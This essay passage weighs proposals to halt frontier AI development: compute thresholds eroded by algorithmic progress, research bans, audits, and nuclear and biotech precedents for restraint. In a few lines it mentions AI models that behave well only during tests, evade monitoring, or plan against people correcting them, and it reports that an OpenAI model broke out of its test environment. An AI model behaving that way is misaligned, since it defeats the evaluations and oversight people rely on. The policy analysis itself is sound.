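The main difficulty is that developers need less and less compute to reach any given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

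Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs only 10^24 after

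log 100 / log 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

In less than three years, a developer could legally train a model as good as one that now takes 100 times the permitted compute. After 5.1 years, training an equally good model would take only 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a week without approval.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had usable data on only three families of models, and their estimates range from no improvement at all to a factor of 50 a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold, which lengthens the 2.6 years to 4.2. These rates also come from a period when researchers could test new methods on ever larger training runs. A halt would probably slow progress, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. If it needs 10^28 FLOP with present methods, sixfold yearly progress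 would bring that requirement down to the 10^24 limit in about five years.

Better algorithms also make hidden clusters more dangerous. The table uses the same assumptions about chip speed as before and doesn't account for the possibility that a very large model won't fit in the memory of 16 chips.

| Hidden cluster | How hard to find | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Time for the same result after two years of sixfold progress |
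|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Quite difficult | 200 years | 5.6 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 3.2 years | 32 days |
| 10,000 H100s | Probably easy | 117 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 H100s | Easy | 12 days | 8 hours |

The international agency that the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) could respond by lowering the limits, as could the draft's technical body. But to keep up with sixfold annual progress, the largest cluster allowed to go unregistered would have to shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than three after one year, and to less than half of one after two. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, and before long ordinary computers.

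New figures from Anthropic suggest there is less time to put a halt in place than many people had thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

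In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on tracking compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26. Both points are fair. The draft's ceiling is 100 times lower than 10^26, so it would still rule out most attempts to train such models today, though not for as long as it otherwise would.

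Existing laws are in a worse position, since California's uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which offsets about 1.3 years of progress at a rate of sixfold a year.

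### What a ban on research would involve

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, lets people train models across many scattered sites, or improves AI chips or how they are made. The technical body would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

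Even an imperfect ban could slow progress. If it cut the yearly improvement in efficiency from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold saving in compute would take 11 years instead of 2.6. Most AI researchers want a salary, colleagues and publications, and a law could take these away from anyone who did forbidden work. But one discovery can undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

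The transformer also shows how hard it is to define forbidden research. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper about machine translation, which looks like a particular application. Similarly, a student training a small program to read X-rays might find a trick that halves the cost of training any model. Under the draft, she would have to report the discovery through a secure channel and keep it out of her thesis. The technical body would answer questions about what the rules covered and revise the rules as the field changed, but neither she nor her supervisor could have known at the start that the project would become illegal.

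Banning research seriously restricts free inquiry, and Scher and colleagues agree that it is normally a bad idea. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if algorithms keep improving, governments will have to choose between monitoring everyone's computers and accepting the danger. They consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it were possible. Monitoring several thousand specialists would intrude on far fewer people.

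Advocates of a halt have mixed precedents for restricting research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* in 1979. The United States also treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but strong encryption software had been spreading over the internet since 1991. Algorithms are more like encryption than like plutonium, since people can copy them for free. Asilomar supports the claim that scientists will sometimes accept prohibitions voluntarily, but the biologists gave up only a few experiments. A ban on AI research would cover the central work of a field, possibly for decades.

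The draft also needs updating. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much towards building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on catching new training runs. But AI systems now do part of AI research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how large that part is. A halt that began now would leave these systems running, so inspectors would have to check what people asked them to do. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder than detecting training, and it would also expose the private work of many ordinary users.

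### Surveillance and the concentration of power

To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials could watch that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Officials would probably notice a large secret project, but they might miss a few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers.

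Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse such a system, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse by keeping the authorities' powers narrow, sharing control between countries and making the system more transparent.

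This answer is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon. Those who think it is decades away, or impossible, see a guaranteed loss of privacy in exchange for protection against an unlikely danger. The draft's safeguards also protect the United States and China from each other much better than they protect anyone else. The council can amend the agreement without the other members' votes, and a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Carlsmith's fear that an international halt could concentrate power applies strongly here.

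The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a different way to control research. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would make all AI research public, so that everyone could see what others were doing and object to it. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the published research would include training code and designs, and that anyone could run any experiment a company's own researchers could. Governments could ban particular methods after seeing their effects, instead of guessing in advance. Dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders, so power would be less concentrated.

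But publishing every improvement would also make it available to hidden projects. Plan A depends on governments monitoring every cluster large enough to use the published methods, so Anthropic's figures are a bigger problem for Plan A than for MIRI's draft. Another commenter on backslashN's post concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that the pause could not last as long.

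### Lighter designs

As a much less intrusive first step, companies could regularly report how much computing power goes to customers, safety work and research on stronger models, and independent auditors could check the reports. Lifland (2026) proposes this in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. He argues that nearly any limit on AI research depends on audited reports like these, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was watching.

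In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15 percent cap on the share of computing power that a company can use for research on stronger models. In their example, a company starts at 64 percent and moves most of the difference to serving customers. Enforcing the cap would not require banning publications or interviewing scientists. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a catastrophe, and would use it to set up a stricter system.

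Agreed limits on capability can keep working as algorithms improve, at least in principle. OpenAI's proposed limits use perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is the same measure on another scale. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. If a new algorithm achieves the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a limit on loss still applies, unlike a limit on FLOP. Researchers can also measure loss during training and stop before they reach the limit.

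Loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning is the main reason for these differences. Anthropic's Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push companies to do more of it, which could create new alignment problems. He would instead combine tests of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI research the models perform.

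Those tests would measure danger better than a count of operations does. But a company can test a finished model only after building it, and a dangerous model might behave well during the tests. Outsiders also need enough access to confirm the results. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Readers can reasonably trust METR's word, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't, and it would need to see much of that evidence before it limited its own companies in return.

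## Whether the comparisons carry over to AI

How relevant the history of nuclear technology and biology is to AI depends on what caused events in those fields and whether the same causes are at work in AI.

### What makes an analogy good evidence

In an argument from analogy, someone observes that two things are alike in some ways and infers that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and spin on an axis, and several have moons.

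Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy, because many similarities are irrelevant and some count against the conclusion. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was more likely to support life then because cold makes life harder.

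The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The known similarities must be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer, and the two things must not differ in any way essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a step forward but too restrictive. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed from them that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal.

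Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, asks anyone who offers an analogy to state a clear, generalisable connection between the known features and the outcome in the original case. A critic then looks for a difference that would keep the connection from holding in the new case.

Writers often compare AI with nuclear weapons on the grounds that both promise a military advantage. That advantage is why governments wanted the bomb, so the more military value AI has, the less reason there is to expect controls on AI to do as well as controls on the bomb.

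### The features that decide the matter

| | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of use | War and deterrence | Mostly electricity | Research, later medicine and farming | Almost any intellectual work |
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Reactor fuel and very expensive plants | Special enzymes, soon widely available | Advanced chips for training, far fewer for running a copy |
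| Who develops it | Governments | State and private companies, under licence | University scientists, mostly on public grants | Private companies |
| Ease of detection | Tests are easy to detect, secret enrichment is harder | Very easy | Hard, but scientists wanted to publish | Easy for large data centres, hard for small clusters and new algorithms |
| Separating safe from dangerous work | Partly, by level of enrichment | Fairly well, plant by plant | Fairly well, by source of the DNA | Poorly |
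| Agreement about the risk | Strong after Hiroshima | Experts and public often disagreed | Broad agreement that there might be one | Deep disagreement |
| Containing failures and learning from them | Possible for accidents, not for a full-scale war | Possible, at high cost | Possible, as far as anyone could test | Possible so far, doubtful for superintelligence |

Countries were able to slow the spread of nuclear weapons largely because fissile material is hard to make. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, at least for the largest training runs. This was far from obvious a decade ago, when *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cited writers who expected AI to need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and so to be much easier to hide. The paper added that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which others might notice. That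 has been true of frontier models, though better algorithms may eventually reduce the infrastructure needed and make AI easier to hide, as the cited writers expected.

The comparison with uranium becomes much weaker once someone has trained a model. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, see no equivalent in nuclear history to the release of a trained model's weights. After Soviet spies stole the design of the bomb, their country still had years of work to do on uranium and plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Chip controls could therefore be much better at delaying the first dangerous model than at stopping copies of it from spreading.

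Another important difference is that nobody can reliably separate safe AI work from dangerous work. An inspector can measure whether uranium is fit for a reactor or a bomb, and NIH could sort experiments by where the DNA came from. But the same AI model may help one chemist design a drug and another design a poison, and the amount of training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. This makes it difficult to draft a halt that covers only dangerous work. It is equally a problem for people who would rather manage AI than stop it, because regulators managed reactors and recombinant DNA largely by permitting some things and forbidding others.

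Because AI has so many uses, a halt would sacrifice more benefits and more people would oppose it. A ban on new reactors mainly affected electricity companies and their customers, who had other ways to get power. A halt to frontier AI would affect hospitals, software firms and armies at once, though they could keep using existing models.

Biologists accepted limits on their research partly because they needed the NIH's money. AI research is privately funded, so governments would need laws to restrict it, but they already license privately owned reactors. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Domestic law could bind the American companies that lead the field, but not the foreign rivals they usually cite as their reason for not stopping.

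The argument that research should continue depends mostly on whether people can contain a failure and learn from it. Engineers modified reactors after Chernobyl, and biologists tested a mouse virus in a sealed room, but there have been no small nuclear wars to learn from. People who say that humanity "managed" nuclear technology are therefore grouping the danger of reactor accidents, which engineers reduced by trial and error, with nuclear war, which has not happened so far.

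Present AI models are more like reactors in that people can notice and fix their failures. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the intrusion into its systems, and the flaws were fixable. The two sides disagree about whether a failure of superintelligence would be more like a reactor accident or a nuclear war. Comparisons with earlier technologies can't settle this, because none of those technologies could plan against the people trying to correct them.

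### What scholars have drawn from the comparisons

Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by whether they threatened safety or security, were dual use, were expensive to compete in developing, and involved physical things that could be controlled. Only nuclear technology had all four characteristics. He classed genetic engineering as not dual use despite the Soviet biological weapons programme, but he was describing policy around the time of Asilomar and treated such weapons separately.

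He concluded that AI resembles "all these examples, and none of them", and that the right model depends on how it develops. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can control, nuclear institutions are a useful guide. If the risks are minimal, governments can mostly leave AI to the private sector, as they did with the internet. He warned that if AI is dangerous but cheap to build, aggressive controls may backfire, as they did with encryption. In that case he preferred the kind of cooperation between scientists and public bodies that governed genetic engineering.

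AI in 2026 fits two of these descriptions at once. The leading models are expensive and depend on scarce chips, while models that anyone can download are only months behind them. Controls modelled on nuclear institutions could therefore cover the leading models today but might not cover models with the same abilities a year later.

Vermeer also thinks a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed unless people agree about the risks it is meant to address. He notes that even many of those who signed the 2023 letter ignored its call for a pause. Biologists found it easier to agree in 1974 than people did in later debates about editing human embryos. AI looks more like those later debates, which involved more people, more money and harder ethical questions.

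But some of this assessment is out of date. In 2024 Vermeer wrote that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of scenarios of nuclear war. Since then an OpenAI model has broken out of its test environment, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development. There is still no consensus, but a government would now have much less trouble finding industry leaders who take the danger seriously.

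Hatz reviewed the wider literature that applies nuclear history to AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear technology or its history. She kept 43 and sorted them into four areas, which were the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. The 43 are therefore a poor sample for judging how many scholars reject the comparison altogether.

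Her main finding is that the nuclear comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. It can supply concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from a grab for superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the project. It can also show what would not work. Many scholars have considered an "IAEA for AI", and most conclude that copying the agency would be a mistake, since software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster than an institution can. Finally, precedents such as the 1946 plan for an international agency can make equally ambitious ideas for AI respectable.

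This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support the reply by analogy. Someone can borrow a concept from the Cold War without claiming that AI will turn out as nuclear weapons did. Opponents of a halt who cite nuclear history are claiming either that it will or that what was wise then is wise now. Both claims require a close similarity between the two cases, which Hatz's three uses do not.

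Nuclear comparisons can also encourage a race to build advanced AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that these comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race towards advanced AI. The next year, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts have paid too little attention to command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

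She finds the comparison partly useful for command and control. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval, and a few company heads decide, similarly alone, whether to release AI models that could eventually help people harm millions. In both cases, it is dangerous to give one person so much responsibility. But much of the harm from a released model would come later, through the people who misuse it, whereas a nuclear weapon kills directly. She quotes two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to publicly releasing such a capability.

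Gibbons criticises a nuclear analogy but does not argue for faster AI development. She wants the American government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

### Has anyone given up something this useful?

Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed the proposed responses to artificial general intelligence and rejected relinquishment as unworkable. They knew of no comparable general, multi-use technology that people had given up for good, and no theoretical reason to expect this to change. But they supported regulation, because many technologies are already under international rules and they thought an AI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. Sotala was then at MIRI, which now campaigns for a global moratorium.

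The environmental writer Bill McKibben offered several precedents for stopping. China gave up ocean voyages in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. More recently, Western countries turned against the pesticide DDT, ozone-damaging gases, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that American farmers grow modified crops widely. DDT and the ozone-damaging gases had reasonable substitutes, but general AI probably has none.

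These answers are good if the question is whether people can give up a technology forever, but they are much weaker against a moratorium. Japan's rulers restricted guns for about 250 years, though they never got rid of them entirely, and a halt to frontier AI that lasted a tenth as long would give alignment researchers 25 years. The better objection is that Japan, unlike any country leading in AI, had little contact with foreign rivals for most of that time, and it armed itself quickly when Western warships arrived in the 1850s.

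The absence of a precedent for abandoning a general technology is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because there have been few such technologies. Suppose there were twenty, such as steam power and electricity, and people abandoned none of them. Even if each had a 14 percent chance of being abandoned, all twenty would still survive about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The evidence is weaker still because hardly anyone tried to abandon most of them. But that was probably because they were so useful, and AI is useful too.

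Sotala and Yampolskiy also report the sociologist James Hughes's objection to using biological weapons as a precedent. Countries renounced the weapons, but none gave up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, nor should they have. Hughes sees no such dividing line between safe and dangerous work on general AI.

Hughes is right that the Biological Weapons Convention is a bad precedent for ending all AI research. It is a better precedent for what most supporters of a halt now propose. MIRI's moratorium, for example, would probably allow narrow medical systems, much as the convention allowed vaccines. Hughes's point about the dividing line is harder to answer. A limit on training compute provides a line that inspectors could check without having to guess at anyone's intentions, as they would have had to do with biological weapons. But it would also stop many harmless and valuable models.

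Historians of restraint think pessimists have overlooked many other cases. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collects more than a dozen in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas also includes a case from AI itself, where neural networks may have arrived decades late because early hardware and funding favoured a different approach.

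AI Impacts has collected similar cases. It reports that opposition to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, has prevented even research. That is too strong, since scientists still study the subject with computer models. Regulators have also made it very hard to run challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

The group uses these cases to answer the claim that banned research just moves abroad. It argues that centres of innovation are hard to build, so when regulation destroys one, it usually doesn't reappear elsewhere. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but the vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. This argument is a useful correction to Kurzweil and More, but it applies less well to AI, because China already has strong laboratories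 and would not have to build a new centre.

Maas does not think the precedents mean that halting AI would be easy. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive and risky long before they could have been any use to a customer, whereas companies can sell each new AI model while they work on the next.

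### What the lists of examples leave out

Both sides choose their examples from a historical record that makes restraint look rarer than it was. Maas points out that people remember frightening weapons that exist and forget those that nobody built. When people hear of an abandoned project, they may assume that it could never have worked, even if its makers stopped out of caution.

Lists of abandoned technologies have the opposite fault. They contain plenty of examples but don't show how often people built the other technologies. Many of the abandoned ones were also of little value, so giving them up was easy. Suppose that 200 dangerous technologies were once possible, and that people dealt with them as follows:

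| | Abandoned | Built | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | 55 | 40 | 58% |
| High value | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| All | 60 | 140 | 30% |

Suppose also that the public remembers 90 percent of the technologies people built and 20 percent of those they abandoned. It would then remember 126 built and 12 abandoned, and estimate the rate of restraint at 9 percent instead of 30. Maas's correction is right about technologies in general. But AI belongs in the high-value row, where the true rate is 5 percent, so in this example the public's uncorrected estimate of 9 percent is closer to the rate for AI's row than the corrected 30 percent.

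The numbers are invented, and the value of a real technology is hard to judge. An abandoned technology may look worthless partly because nobody spent decades improving it. The first reactors and computers would not have looked very valuable if work on them had stopped immediately. Some of the 55 easy cases might therefore have been hard ones, which would make restraint over valuable technologies more common than the table suggests. Still, many cases would have to be misclassified for the two rows to look alike.

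Another bias favours the claim that humanity has always managed. In his newsletter *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that the historical analogies people choose for the present are usually comforting and therefore misleading. One of his examples is the belief that the nuclear arms race "was managed". Everyone who draws lessons from the Cold War lives in a world where it did not end in a full-scale nuclear war. If it had, far fewer people would be alive to write about it, and nobody would cite it as reassurance.

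### Which premises survive

The claim that people cannot halt AI research depends on the premise that they failed to halt research in nuclear technology and biochemistry, but not on those fields having been as dangerous as AI. The biologists' moratorium and the abandoned bomb programmes contradict that premise. Both fields as a whole continued, but hardly anyone tried to stop them, so their survival is weak evidence that nobody could have.

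The remaining premise is that AI shares the features that made a halt impossible in these fields. This holds best for broad, permanent halts, which would be even less likely to last in AI. AI is more widely useful than reactors or recombinant DNA were, companies can profit from it at every stage, and research on algorithms is cheap and needs no scarce materials or equipment. A moratorium of a few years on the largest training runs looks more feasible, because few companies can carry them out and their data centres are hard to hide. The main obstacle would then be rivalry between the United States and China. The nuclear record on rivalry is mixed, with a failed plan in 1946 and a successful treaty in 1968.

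The argument against halting AI research depends heavily on the premise that AI is no more dangerous than the technologies it is compared with. If superintelligence carries no more risk than a reactor, Germany's nuclear phase-out is a strong warning against stopping. But the good safety record of reactors is nearly irrelevant if a single AI failure could end humanity.

Recombinant DNA and nuclear power strongly support the premise that continuing research was right, although biologists managed the danger of recombinant DNA partly by stopping. Nuclear weapons support the premise only weakly, because people may simply have been lucky.

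AI resembles the successful cases in the way that matters if people would survive its failures and learn from them. They have done so with the models built so far, which is a good reason to let research on similar models continue. To extend the argument to superintelligence, opponents of a halt would have to show that people could correct a first serious failure. They can't show this from the history of reactors or gene splicing. Supporters of a halt can't prove the opposite from history either, so they have to argue directly that the risk is large and that a delay would reduce it.
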